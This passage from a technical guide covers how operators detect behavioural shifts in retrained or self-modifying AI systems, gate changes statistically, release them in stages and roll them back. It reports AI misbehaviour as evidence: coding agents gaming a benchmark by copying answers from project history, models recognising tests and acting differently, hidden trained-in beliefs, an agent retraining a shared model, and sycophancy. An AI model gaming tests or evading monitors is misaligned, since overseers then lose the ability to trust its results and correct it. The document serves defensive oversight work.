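Named measures cover only what somebody thought to count. A two-sample test can instead take whole outputs from two versions and check whether both sets could plausibly have come from the same source. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) does this by comparing pairs of outputs with a kernel, a rule that scores how alike two outputs are. In the form used by Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, it is

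MMD = average *k*(old, old) + average *k*(new, new) − 2 × average *k*(old, new)

where *k* is the kernel, and each average covers pairs drawn from the versions named. If the versions behave alike, mixed pairs are as similar as pairs from one version and the terms cancel. If they differ, mixed pairs are less alike and the result is positive.

A simple kernel scores 1 if two outputs are the same and 0 otherwise. Suppose the hypothetical assistant used to begin every build repair by correcting the code, and the new checkpoint does so 70% of the time and upgrades packages the other 30%. Two old repairs always match, two new ones match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and an old and a new one match with probability 0.7. The MMD is 1 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.7 = 0.18. *AgentProv* (2026) uses a kernel of this kind to compare which tools an agent chooses in response to the same type of prompt. The shift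 in the example would show up within a few dozen failed builds, provided someone had recorded the first step of each repair.

To decide whether a score is too high to be chance, the operator can pool the outputs, then repeatedly shuffle them into two random groups and recompute the MMD. If the real score exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, it is significant at the 5% level.

Exact matches between long replies are rare, so Gao and colleagues used a kernel that counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as compressing the weights to save money or adding a hidden watermark to the text. It was much weaker against a milder form of compression. It could detect fine-tuning after a single pass through the training data, even when the researchers had trained the model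 on code and tested it on encyclopaedia text.

They then tested 31 commercial services that claimed to run Meta's Llama models, and 11 produced outputs that differed from those of Meta's published weights. This suggests the method would be useful in change review. An operator who moves a model to new servers, or compresses it, may want to call the result a replacement in kind, and a significant MMD is evidence against that claim.

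The MMD test is less helpful for a system that retrains all the time, because a difference in wording may have no practical importance. When Gao and colleagues compared the MMD between services with the difference in their accuracy on programming tasks, the MMD explained only about 39% of the variation. The test is also not especially sensitive. Chauvin and colleagues compared detection methods on 290 modified models, many only slightly changed. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the MMD test scored 0.67 and their own method scored 0.92.

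### Watching continuously

If an operator checks results as they arrive and stops as soon as a difference looks significant, an ordinary test will produce false flags more often than its stated rate. For example, a 5% test checked this way at five evenly spaced points has about a 14% chance of a false flag. Sequential tests adjust for repeated checks to keep that chance at the chosen level.

Factories have used the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, since the 1950s. It adds up small shortfalls from an expected value until they amount to something. To watch for a fall, the operator computes

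*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + (*b* − *x*ₜ) − *k*)

where *x*ₜ is the latest reading, *b* is the baseline rate and *S* starts at zero. The allowance *k*, which has nothing to do with the kernel above, absorbs ordinary variation and is usually half the fall that the operator wants to catch. A flag goes up when *S* exceeds a limit *h*.

If each reading for the hypothetical assistant comes from a batch of 600 sessions, the standard deviation of a reading is about 2 points. With a baseline of 60% and an allowance of 1 point, successive readings of 58%, 57% and 59% would take the sum to 1, 3 and 3. None of these readings is remarkable alone, but with a run of them the sum would eventually reach the limit.

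A higher limit gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a change. According to the standard tables for CUSUM charts, a limit of 8 points would give a false alarm about once in 340 batches, or 200,000 sessions, and would catch a fall to 58% after about 5,000 sessions on average. A limit of 10 points would make false alarms nearly three times rarer and add about 1,200 sessions to the delay. The longer delay is acceptable if the fall affects only quality, but not if each extra session exposes a user to harm.

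CUSUM appears to need fewer sessions than the fixed comparison partly because it treats the baseline rate as known. If the true rate had been 59%, an unchanged assistant would trigger the 10-point limit after about 38 batches on average. The operator therefore has to measure the baseline on many more sessions than a single comparison would use.

A newer kind of sequential test works by betting. In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) gave the same prompts to an old and a new version and scored every reply for a behaviour such as toxicity. The test bets an imaginary stake on whether a small neural network, trained on the earlier scores, can tell the two versions apart. The stake starts at 1 and grows or shrinks with each batch. If the behaviour has not changed, no betting strategy can increase the stake on average, and the chance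 that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The operator can therefore check after every batch and flag a change when the stake reaches 20.

Richter and colleagues also let the operator set a tolerance, so that the test ignores changes too small to matter. When they fine-tuned models to remove safety training, the test without a tolerance caught even the least altered versions of Llama 3 in nearly 80% of trials, using at most 2,000 prompts and with false alarms below 5%. The test needs a reliable way of scoring the behaviour. Richter and colleagues caution that it is not designed to find isolated changes such as a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular input sets off.

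The 5% limit applies to one test of one version, so a system that changes itself hundreds of times needs a limit that covers all the tests together. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) sets a fixed error budget for the whole series of self-modifications, and each decision to accept a change uses up part of it. An error means accepting a change that is not an improvement, so a stricter budget makes the gate reject more changes. Sengupta left the gate for harness edits out of the live coding experiments because it took too long to run, which suggests that it would be hard to use in a fast release cycle.

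### Finding changes that nobody named

A reviewer could ask another AI model to read the logs and point out anything suspicious, but that model may overlook a trick it has not seen before. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes how some coding agents found the answers to test problems by reading a project's saved history. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 such an action, it called the action a routine step and recognised the problem only after they gave it a report of the exploit.

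The tool Hodoscope has a language model summarise each action in general terms, such as "search for a function definition", and places similar summaries close together on a map. It then highlights the areas where one group of agents is much more active than the others. A person reads a few actions from each highlighted area and decides whether they matter.

Using Hodoscope, the researchers discovered that agents could cheat on Commit0, a test in which an agent must rewrite code that has been removed from a project. Agents could copy the original code from the project's history. After the maintainers closed this loophole, the score of one model, MiniMax-M2.5, fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. Across three sets of logs, a reviewer following Hodoscope's suggested order would have reached the first confirmed case of cheating within about four actions, compared with between 6 and 91 in random order.

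For a learning system, the groups could be the approved baseline and the new checkpoint. Hodoscope would then probably highlight a cluster of package upgrades even if no one had thought to count them. However, an action that occurs in only one or two runs may not form a visible cluster, and a fault common to both versions will not stand out. Because the tool maps single actions, it could also miss a strategy that puts familiar steps in a new order. Comparing sequences, as *Agent Drift* does, would help detect such a strategy.

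Once a reviewer has found a new behaviour, giving examples of it to an AI monitor can make the monitor better or worse. When Zhong and colleagues tried this, weaker monitors improved, but the strongest one went from catching 86% of cheating to 58% at the same rate of false alarms. They suspect that the examples led it to focus less on other kinds of cheating. An operator should test a monitor again after changing its instructions.

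Other methods compare the replies of two versions of a model. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave both versions 1,000 real users' prompts, had a language model describe how each pair of replies differed, and grouped the descriptions into general claims, which they checked on 500 new prompts. Between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, they found formatting changes that Google had not documented, including a rise in the share of replies with tables from 0.7% to 13.9%. In a model trained on risky financial advice, they correctly identified a tendency to give harmful advice, although it appeared on only 3.4% of the prompts.

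The comparison did not detect a hidden assumption in a third model, which its makers had trained to treat every user as female. Few of the prompts could have exposed this assumption, and the model never stated it. The comparison can find only differences that the chosen prompts bring out.

In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compare the scores that each version gives to every possible next token, rather than the finished text. They run both versions over ordinary web pages and list the tokens whose scores rose most often. A model trained on documents about baking may favour the word "cake" even on a page about something else. They tested this on a model that other researchers had given 52 odd beliefs, such as that recipes score better if they include chocolate, and had then trained to hide them. The list contained clues to about a third of the beliefs. Other reference texts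 revealed different beliefs, and Spanish text, for instance, exposed one about colour words in Spanish. Any one list is therefore incomplete, and a reviewer can use a word like "chocolate" to decide where to look but can't tell from it what the model will do.

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compare two models by training a separate program to break their activations down into features, some shared and some belonging to only one model. The features they found included one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in a Qwen model and one for American exceptionalism in a Llama model. When they strengthened or weakened a feature, the model's answers usually changed as expected. In tests on artificial data, where they knew the real differences, their version of the method found more of them than earlier versions did but also reported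 more false ones. They consider this a good trade-off for safety audits, where missing a real difference is worse than investigating a false one. They suggest that such a comparison could have exposed GPT-4o's sycophancy before release, but they did not test this.

None of these studies followed a product through hundreds of releases. Most compared models with large or planted differences, so their success rates are probably higher than an operator would get when comparing one checkpoint with the next. An operator could run a comparison that needs few resources on every release and keep the more demanding ones for full reviews. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* goes further, describing how OpenAI collected a candidate model's responses in simulated use, searched them for new kinds of misbehaviour and predicted how often each would occur after release. The estimates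 were informative for four models in the GPT-5 series, although simulating tools realistically remained difficult.

### When the users change and the system does not

The edit rate can fall even if the assistant's behaviour has not changed. Suppose the assistant edits files in 70% of sessions in which users ask for a repair and 20% of sessions in which they ask a question. If 80% of sessions are repairs and the rest are questions, the overall rate is 60%. If a university course then adopts the assistant and questions rise from 20% to 24% of sessions, the overall rate falls to 58%. The test raises a flag, although the edit rate for each type of session is the same as before.

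A change in what users ask for can also hide a real change in the system's behaviour. If questions fell to 16% of sessions while the edit rate on repairs dropped from 70% to 67.6%, the overall edit rate would still be 60%.

The operator can separate a change in the assistant's behaviour from a change in the mix of requests by comparing versions within each type of request, or by calculating what the overall rate would be with the old mix. This works only for differences that the log records. If users start asking questions because the assistant has become worse at repairs, the adjustment also removes part of the real effect.

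Assigning users at random to the old and new versions during the same hours gives a better comparison, because a holiday or a new group of customers then affects both equally. Each user should stay on one version, since someone who switches may carry habits from one to the other. But this method exposes some people to the new version before anyone knows whether it is safe. Before release, the operator can instead test both versions on the same fixed set of requests. Changes in the users cannot affect that test, but the requests may go out of date, and a model may behave differently if it detects a test.

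### Setting thresholds by consequence

Statistical significance measures how hard a difference is to explain by chance, not how dangerous it is. Kempf and colleagues found a roughly twentyfold rise in the use of tables, which would pass any significance test but harm nobody. They also found harmful advice on 3.4% of prompts, which could ruin people.

Rare actions are the hardest to detect. Suppose a new checkpoint deletes files outside the user's project in one session in 10,000. The operator would need about 30,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing this even once, and the 9,500 sessions that suffice for the edit rate would contain no example nearly 40% of the time. At 100,000 sessions a day, the checkpoint would delete such files about ten times a day. Comparing rates is unsuitable for an action this rare. One confirmed case should raise a flag, and the operator should look for the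 action in tests designed to provoke it.

The threshold should therefore depend on how harmful a missed change would be. If missing a change would be 100 times as bad as spending the time to check a flag, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance that the flag is real and serious exceeds 1 in 100. Staff time limits how many flags an operator can check, so a lower threshold for serious measures usually means a higher one for the rest. The hypothetical operator might divide its 50 measures as follows and add a list of forbidden or unfamiliar actions.

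| If the operator misses the change | Example | When to flag | False flags a day from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm from a single case | Deleting files outside the project, editing the test records, using a tool for the first time | The first confirmed case | None, apart from errors in the log |
| Serious harm if the rate changes (10 measures) | Share of malicious requests refused | Any difference significant at the 1% level | 0.48 |
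| Worse quality or a different style (40 measures) | Edit rate, length of replies | A difference of at least 2 points, significant at the 0.1% level | At most 0.19 |

This produces about two false flags every three days, compared with 12 a day when every measure uses the 5% level. It also tests the serious measures more sensitively than a uniform 0.1% level would. Rates close to 0% or 100% vary less than those in the middle, so a change of the same size takes fewer requests to detect. To detect a fall in refusals from 99% to 98% at the 1% level, the operator would need about 3,400 test requests per version, far fewer than for an equal fall in the edit rate.

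The 2-point minimum in the last row prevents flags for trivial changes in a very popular assistant, since almost any difference is statistically significant across millions of sessions. It should not apply to the serious measures, where a half-point fall may mean thousands of people receiving help with an attack.

Some measures are hard to classify. Jackson and colleagues found that Composer's edit rate, which looks like a measure of quality, fell because the model had begun asking questions to avoid risky edits. An operator can link measures so that a fall in edits together with a rise in questions is flagged at a lower threshold than either change alone. The operator should write down each threshold and the reason for it before seeing the new version's results, because a team that is eager to release can easily find a reason to dismiss a difference.

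## Testing a change before it takes effect, and releasing it in stages

When a flag shows that a new version behaves differently, the operator still has to find out whether the difference is harmful before releasing that version. For example, the hypothetical coding assistant's new checkpoint often repairs failed builds by upgrading packages. The operator tests this checkpoint while the old one keeps serving users.

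### Keeping the tests out of the learner's reach

Before any test starts, the operator has to make sure the system under test cannot influence the result. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, list four things a proposed change must not be able to bypass or rewrite: the evaluator, access to the test data, the program that decides, and the record of how much risk earlier decisions have used up. If a restart wiped the record, the system would get a fresh allowance of risk. The operator therefore has to enter each test in the record before seeing the results, and keep the entry even if the test fails or stops early. Approvals do not carry over when the operator changes the evaluator.

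*HarnessEvolve* (Jiang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among four separate agents, one each to carry out tasks, judge the results, propose changes and decide whether to accept them. The agent doing the tasks therefore has no way to game the decision. The deciding agent rejects any change that copies answers from the training tasks or fills the prompt with worked examples, since either can raise the score without making the agent doing the tasks more capable. It accepts a change only if results improve on the current batch of tasks and do not get worse on recent batches. This division would offer little protection if the learner could retrain the model behind the deciding agent, as the agent in Irregular's experiment retrained a model that other services shared.

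For the coding assistant, the operator could run the new checkpoint on machines that hold copies of the test projects but not the expected results. A separate computer would log the commands.

### Replaying recorded cases

When the operator replays failed builds from its logs, it has to give the old and new checkpoints the same starting point, including the catalogue of packages available on the day of the original build. Otherwise, the new checkpoint might install something released since. *SafeEvolve* (2026) changes one component of the harness at a time and tests the old and new harness on the same tasks, so that any difference in results can be attributed to that component. An operator cannot test the changes in a retrained checkpoint one at a time like this.

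Replaying recorded failures can show that a plausible fix doesn't work. In Sengupta's coding system, about half of one group of proposed edits failed to apply. The likely cause seemed to be that the model had copied the plus and minus signs that mark changed lines along with the code, and most programmers would have removed the signs. When the system tried this on 34 recorded failures, it fixed none of them, because the main problem was that the edits referred to code an earlier patch had already replaced.

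*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, September 2026) reports a larger trial in which agents wrote their own rules. As the agent works, an evaluator scores it from 0 to 1 on several measures. If progress stalls or drops well below its best, and a closer look finds a specific fault such as a wrong tool call, the system saves the session as a test case and notifies the agent. The agent then writes a rule to prevent the fault, such as checking a file's path before deleting anything. The agent cannot edit the evaluator, the gate, the saved cases or the record of decisions.

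The gate reruns up to three sessions with the same kind of failure, and up to two "protected" sessions in which the agent had done well on some measures. It admits the rule if two conditions hold:

- the measure that the rule is meant to improve rises by at least 0.05 on at least one of the failed sessions;
- no measure drops by 0.05 or more on any replayed session.

One such drop is enough for rejection, however large the improvement elsewhere.

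### What the gate caught

Tayebati and colleagues ran the same agents with and without this system in 16 matched pairs, covering four models and four sets of tasks: jobs in simulated everyday apps, command-line work, and customer service for an airline and for a shop. The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the gate rejected 1,062 of them, 383 because they failed replay. Of those 383, 172 had not fixed their target, and the other 211 (55%) had fixed it but damaged something that used to work. Another 420 rules passed replay, so a gate that tested only whether a rule fixed its target would have admitted 631, a third of which caused damage that replay could detect.

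The true number of damaging rules could be higher or lower than 211. The gate used at most two protected sessions and did not select them for relevance to the rule, so it probably missed some damage. But an agent rarely performs identically twice, so a drop of just over 0.05 could be chance. Tayebati and colleagues did not repeat the replays to see how often the gate would reach the same verdict. The evaluator could also be wrong. During development, it marked agents down for using the system's own read-only tools. This complaint appeared in 14% of the explanations the researchers sampled, and new instructions cut that to 0.17%.

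Command-line tasks could not use replay, because each rerun would have required rebuilding the whole environment. Instead, the system watched the next three live sessions and kept the rule if the fault stopped or became at least 5 percentage points less frequent. This trial included no protected sessions, so it could not detect damage elsewhere. It was also easy to pass. If a fault occurred in half of all sessions, a useless rule had a 50% chance of passing. If there was no record of earlier sessions, the system assumed that the fault had occurred every time, so a rule passed if just one of the three sessions was free of the fault. All 70 rules that agents proposed for the command-line tasks passed.

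A rule on trial also has provisional force, so the live agent can follow it before the gate accepts or rejects it. The researchers argue that a trial can't measure anything unless the rule is in force. That is true of a live trial, but a replay can test the rule in a copy of the agent while the live agent works without it. If the agent can delete files or spend money, the operator should hold the rule back until the replay is finished.

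Task completion was higher with the system in all 16 pairs, but only two of the differences were statistically significant. In one of those, on the app tasks, the average score was 0.723 with the system and 0.701 without it. The comparison cannot separate the value of the gate from the value of the rules, because the agents without the system wrote no rules. The researchers designed a version in which agents adopted every rule immediately, but did not run it. They also caution that ungated agents would soon meet different failures and write different rules, so nobody can estimate the outcome by adding the 211 rejected rules back in. The study is good evidence that sensible-looking corrections often do damage, but weak evidence on how much a gate improves an agent's work. One agent's results also declined as rules accumulated, even though each rule had passed the gate.

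Running the tasks cost $177.06 without the system and $211.46 with it. Repair work added $92.90, bringing the total to 1.72 times the cost without the system. Tasks also took roughly 1.7 to 7 times as long, mainly because the agent waited for the evaluator after every turn. The hypothetical assistant's users would not notice a delay before release, but its operator would have to fit the replays into a five-hour cycle.

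### Why repeated proposals defeat an ordinary test

A statistical test, unlike a margin of 0.05, shows the operator how often the gate will be wrong. But checking its results repeatedly raises the error rate for approvals, just as it does for flags, and so does testing one proposal after another. Suppose that none of the hypothetical assistant's checkpoints is a real improvement, and that the gate wrongly approves 5% of them. In a week it would test about 34, with a more than 80% chance of approving at least one. If the learner also sees the results and uses them to write its next proposal, its proposals may come to fit the quirks of the test cases.

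Many self-improving agents use an even weaker rule and keep any change that scores higher than the current version on a small test set. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tried this rule on small language models that revised their own prompts, reusing the same 40 test problems. When no large improvement was available, the models adopted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72 to 100% of those changes were useless or harmful. The most fragile model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy.

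PACE replaces the rule with a bet, much like the test that Richter and colleagues used to detect shifts in behaviour. Both versions attempt the same problems, and the gate ignores any problem that both solve or both fail. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets half of it that the new version will win the next problem on which they differ. A win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss halves it. If the new version is no better than the old one, a win is at most as likely as a loss, so the average multiplier is no more than

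½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 1

and the stake does not grow on average. Statisticians call evidence with this property an e-value. The gate accepts the change when the stake reaches 20, which limits the chance of error to 5% however often the operator looks. That takes eight straight wins, or ten wins if there is one early loss.

In another experiment, ZayxShawn hid one real improvement among many poor proposals. PACE adopted only the improvement. The simple rule adopted about three changes per run, and 30 to 42% of them were useless or harmful. PACE also needed about 18% fewer evaluations because it could stop early.

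### An error budget for the whole series

PACE limits the chance of error for each proposal, so errors can still add up over a long series. Wu and colleagues limit the chance of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement. Their starting point is the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2003, which rewrites itself only after it has proved that the change is useful. They ask for statistical evidence instead of a proof. The operator chooses a total error budget δ, and one way to divide it is to let test number *k* use

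α = δ ÷ [*k*(*k* + 1)]

These amounts never add up to more than δ, even if the series never ends, because each one equals δ/*k* − δ/(*k* + 1) and the terms cancel. For a change to pass, the stake must reach 1/α. The table applies this schedule to the hypothetical assistant with a budget of 5%, and assumes the gate bets half its stake each time, as PACE does.

| Test number | Share of the budget it may use | Stake needed | Straight wins needed |
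|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% chance of error | 40 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 2,200 | 19 |
| 34 (after a week) | 0.0042% | 23,800 | 25 |
| 1,752 (after a year) | 0.0000016% | 61 million | 45 |

The number of wins grows far more slowly than the stake, so a checkpoint that is clearly better could still pass after a year. A small improvement needs much more evidence. For a simpler test that looks at the results only once, Wu and colleagues show that the following number of paired cases is enough to accept a real gain μ with probability 1 − β:

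*n* = (2 ÷ μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

By this calculation, the operator needs about 51,000 cases for the first test, 82,000 for the tenth and 151,000 after a year to have an 80% chance of accepting a change that brings a gain of 2 percentage points. Starting a new budget each month would not solve the problem of growing tests, because the guarantee would then cover only one month at a time.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on a program that adjusts the settings of a numerical calculation, in 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. Accepting changes after only a quick check led to at least one bad acceptance in 76.5% of the runs. No run with the error budget had one, which puts the true rate below about 0.19%, and the final version solved slightly more tasks (77.7% against 75.8%). The error budget required nearly nine times as many evaluations as the quick check. However, testing every change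 at the 5% level without a shared budget also produced no errors and needed fewer evaluations. In further simulations, the shared budget reduced the share of runs with an error from 3–4% to 0.2% or less, but nearly all the errors it prevented were acceptances of changes that had no effect. It also rejected more real improvements.

A strict budget can stop learning altogether. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) compared five gates on question answering and programming, using two models, 30 rounds of proposals and only 200 validation examples. Their gate, TRUST, limits the expected share of harmful changes among those it accepts, so it can allow more risk after it has accepted several changes. The figures below are averages over the six combinations of task and model.

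| Gate | What it limits | Accepted changes that were not improvements | Gain in score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep any change that scores higher | Nothing | 45.6% | 23.6 |
| PACE | Chance of error for each change | 1.1% | 22.4 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, first version | Chance of any error in the series | None accepted | 0 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, second version | Chance of any error in the series | 0%, with three changes accepted in all | 2.8 |
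| TRUST | Expected share of harmful changes | 2.8% | 24.8 |

TRUST did better in these trials than its guarantee requires. At the settings used, it guarantees that on average no more than 30% of accepted changes will lower the true score by 10 points or more. That rate might be tolerable for the style of an assistant's replies, but not for its refusal of malicious requests. The guarantee also depends on a correction for reusing the same validation examples, and the study gives no way to measure how large it should be. An operator could use a gate like TRUST for quality measures and keep a strict error budget, with far more test cases, for the few measures where one bad acceptance would be serious.

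### When the evidence is not enough

A test that decides whether a change takes effect needs a third result besides pass and fail, for when the evidence is insufficient. Research on safe policy improvement, which studies how to replace a decision rule already in use, provides an example. The algorithm in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) lets the user set a minimum level of performance and an acceptable chance of falling below it. It uses one part of the past data to choose a new rule and the rest to test it. If the test does not show with enough confidence that the new rule reaches the minimum, the algorithm returns "no solution found" and the old rule stays in place.

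This answer does not mean that anyone has shown the change to be harmful. Wu and colleagues give an example of this result from applying their gate to an image classifier. The gate accepted the first candidate, which was 11.9 points more accurate than the original on 25,000 fresh test cases. The second candidate had looked 0.4 points better during development but showed no gain on fresh cases, so the first stayed in place. After a result like this, the operator may collect more evidence, but only with a test designed for repeated checks. Adding cases to an ordinary test until it passes would bring back the original problem.

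Sengupta's gate for harness edits can also return "no solution found", and Sengupta concedes that it might do so indefinitely. The gate took about 90 minutes a round, compared with about 7 for all the other components together, which was too slow for the main live coding runs. In a separate run with only this gate switched on, it accepted no edits, yet the agent solved 36 of 52 problems, the highest score in the study. According to the log, the agent had used the unchanged harness throughout. With that same harness, it had solved 29 in another run. An operator who looked only at the scores would have credited the gate with a large improvement that was due to chance.

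### Shadow running

Recorded cases go out of date, so after a checkpoint passes replay, the operator shadow-tests it on live requests. When a build fails, the new checkpoint repairs a separate copy of the project, and the operator records which packages it would have upgraded. These records show how the checkpoint handles current projects, including kinds missing from the replay collection. Running every request twice takes roughly double the computing power, so the operator may prefer to shadow a random sample.

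Shadow running cannot show how people respond to the new version. Users never see the upgraded project, so they can't keep it, undo it or complain about it. The problem grows over a long session because, from the second message on, the user is replying to the old version. If the new checkpoint asks a question first, the log contains no answer to it. The copy also needs simulated versions of outside services, because a real payment or email would have the real effects that shadow running is meant to avoid.

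A change may also alter users' later requests. Users who discover that the assistant upgrades packages might bring it more broken builds, or stop trusting it with old projects. Sengupta accounts for this by subtracting a penalty from the estimated gain. The penalty is the distance between the old and new versions' reward distributions, multiplied by a number for how strongly a change in the system affects the data it later receives. The operator has to assume that number because no method can estimate it during use with guaranteed accuracy.

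OpenAI's simulations of deployment have a similar limit, because they start from conversations that users had with earlier models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* analysed about 1.3 million de-identified conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It included only users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models, and it left out conversations with file attachments. The operator of a coding assistant would need to include files, since most of the risk lies in what the assistant does to them.

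### Staged release

A staged release can show how users respond, and the operator can calculate how low the rate of harm is likely to be if the first stage passes without any. If the new version causes harm in a share *p* of sessions, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* independent sessions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. So if 3,000 sessions pass without harm, the operator can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If one of the 3,000 sessions is harmful, the limit rises to about 1 in 630.

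Suppose the hypothetical assistant handles 100,000 sessions a day and no harm appears at any stage.

| Share of users | Time at this stage | Sessions | Upper limit on the rate of harm | Harmful sessions a day after full release, at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 days | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| 10% | 3 days | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| 50% | 6 days | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 |

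An operator who released a change to everyone right after the first stage could therefore harm up to 100 sessions a day without having had any warning. But the full sequence takes 12 days, during which training would produce another 57 checkpoints. The operator could use the full sequence only for checkpoints with new methods and a shorter one for the rest. The operator could also release less often, but would then be training on older data.

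The calculation covers only harm that somebody notices during the stage, so the operator should scan the upgraded packages for known security flaws instead of waiting for complaints. It also assumes that sessions are independent, so 3,000 sessions from 300 people are weaker evidence than 3,000 sessions from separate users. The early users should be a random sample, since volunteers may be unusually skilled or forgiving. Early users' approval doesn't prove that a change is safe, as OpenAI learned from the users who liked the sycophantic GPT-4o.

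The operator can limit permissions as well as numbers. Wei and colleagues recommend giving a self-modifying system only the access it needs, for a limited time, and insist that creating a capability must not give the system authority to use it. During the first stage, the assistant might have to ask before upgrading a package, and its permission to install packages might expire on a fixed date unless somebody renews it.

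These methods are less established for agents that revise their own harness. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists work that researchers still have to do, including staged release, test collections that guard against lost abilities, and clear rules for restoring old versions.

### Restoring the old version

If a stage goes badly, the operator restores the old version, so the operator has to keep everything that version needs. Jiang and colleagues save every harness their gate accepts. *SafeEvolve* stores each accepted edit with the evidence for it and the data needed to reverse it. If the system will go on training, the operator needs the training program's internal state as well as the old weights. Wu and colleagues copied both when they installed their new image classifier, and checked the copy's digital fingerprint before training resumed. Operators should rehearse restoring the old version,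 because the process can be slow. OpenAI needed about a day to withdraw its GPT-4o update.

Restoring the old weights does not remove what the new version wrote elsewhere. Memory entries and skills it saved while in service may still influence the old version, so each entry should include the number of the checkpoint that produced it. Gong and colleagues warn that faults can also survive in later skills or models that inherited them, so the operator of the hypothetical assistant would have to keep the withdrawn checkpoint's sessions out of the next round of training.

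Restoring the old checkpoint would also not bring back the old packages in users' projects. The operator could reinstall them if it had recorded every upgrade, but this would not always be safe, because a new package may already have converted a customer's database to a format that the old one cannot read. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend authorisation and limits on spending or physical force for actions with serious consequences. Wu and colleagues add that an operator cannot recover the resources a bad version used, or the improvements that training from a better version might have produced.

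### What the tests may miss

A harmful change can pass every test if none of them exercises the behaviour it damaged. Tayebati and colleagues acknowledge that their gate cannot detect damage to anything outside its saved cases, or any harm that its measures do not capture. Wu and colleagues' statistical guarantee is also limited, because its error budget covers the average score on a chosen measure and does not limit rare disasters. A checkpoint that repaired 3 more builds in every 100 but destroyed a database once in 50,000 sessions would still have a better average score, so the worst actions need separate tests. A learner that makes enough attempts against a fixed set of tests can also eventually produce a harmful change that passes.

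A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently from how it would in real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes one direct way to check for this, using records of real coding work at the UK's AI Security Institute. The researchers show a model one record from a test and one from real work, in random order, and ask which is the test. They also separate clues in the task from clues in the surroundings. A task that arouses suspicion in a test would also do so in real use, so the test may still be a fair guide. A clue in the surroundings, such as a project with no history, is more worrying because it disappears after release.

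The other method is to count how often a model mentions that it is being tested. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares this rate in safety evaluations and in live traffic. Beam's rates were similar, except in tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to ignore its safeguards. In those tests, the model sometimes pointed out the attempt, which may itself be useful behaviour. The count is easy enough to repeat for every checkpoint, but it doesn't detect when a model recognises a test without mentioning it.

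In the first stage of release, the operator can compare the new version's behaviour with what the tests predicted. Suppose the package-upgrading checkpoint upgraded packages in 30% of failed builds during replay and shadow running, but does so in 45% once users see its work. The projects may have changed, or the model may have recognised the tests. The operator should find out which before releasing the checkpoint to more users.

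## Reviewing flagged changes without a backlog

Tests can show that a checkpoint behaves differently and that nothing they measure has broken, but a person still has to decide whether users should get the new behaviour. How well they decide depends on what the review file contains and how many other changes are waiting.

### What the reviewer needs to see

Coding agents already ask their users for many small approvals, and the requests often leave out information users need to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and lists user review as a factor in 105. In 80 reports, users had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the request displayed a command but not its effect on the files. Someone who approves a command to run a setup script, for example, also approves whatever code the script contains. AI reviewers also have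 difficulty when they lack information. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), an AI judge flagged a faulty answer only when the researchers also gave it three source passages.

The file on a learned change should therefore contain:

- what changed, as a measured difference in behaviour;
- example cases, with the same request handled by the old version and the new one;
- the likely reason that training rewarded the change;
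- the test results, including what the tests could not measure;
- who the change affects, and how many of them there are;
- how to undo it;
- an expiry date.

The reason a behaviour was rewarded is the easiest item to omit, but the reviewer needs it to predict where else the behaviour will appear. A checkpoint that asks questions because requests are ambiguous will ask fewer when users write clearer requests, but one that asks because questions are never penalised will ask more as the work gets harder.

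Reviewers should see the monitoring results before any explanation from the learning system. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends this order for approval requests, because a model can give a reassuring reason for a dangerous command.

The expiry date has to be the date the approval actually ends. At PBF's refinery in Martinez, California, the "planned removal date" on some temporary repairs was only the date of the next reassessment, according to Contra Costa Health's *Final Findings from December 2023 Unannounced Inspection at PBF Martinez Refining Company* (2024). The inspectors advised the refinery to record the actual removal date, the repair's design life and the next review date separately. Software can enforce the expiry date of a learned change by restoring the old behaviour on that date unless somebody renews the approval.

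The queue should accept only complete files. *Keys to Avoid Making A Dog's Breakfast Out of Your MOC System* (Tew, Waugh and colleagues, 2014), written by consultants and refinery staff, describes the electronic system for management of change (MOC) at Irving Oil's refinery in New Brunswick. The system included a checklist for reviewers, but most did not use it because it was optional. The refinery decided to make the checklist mandatory and to stop changes from moving forward until staff had filled in the required forms.

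### A completed review

In the following invented review, the hypothetical coding assistant has begun asking questions instead of editing, much as Composer did.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
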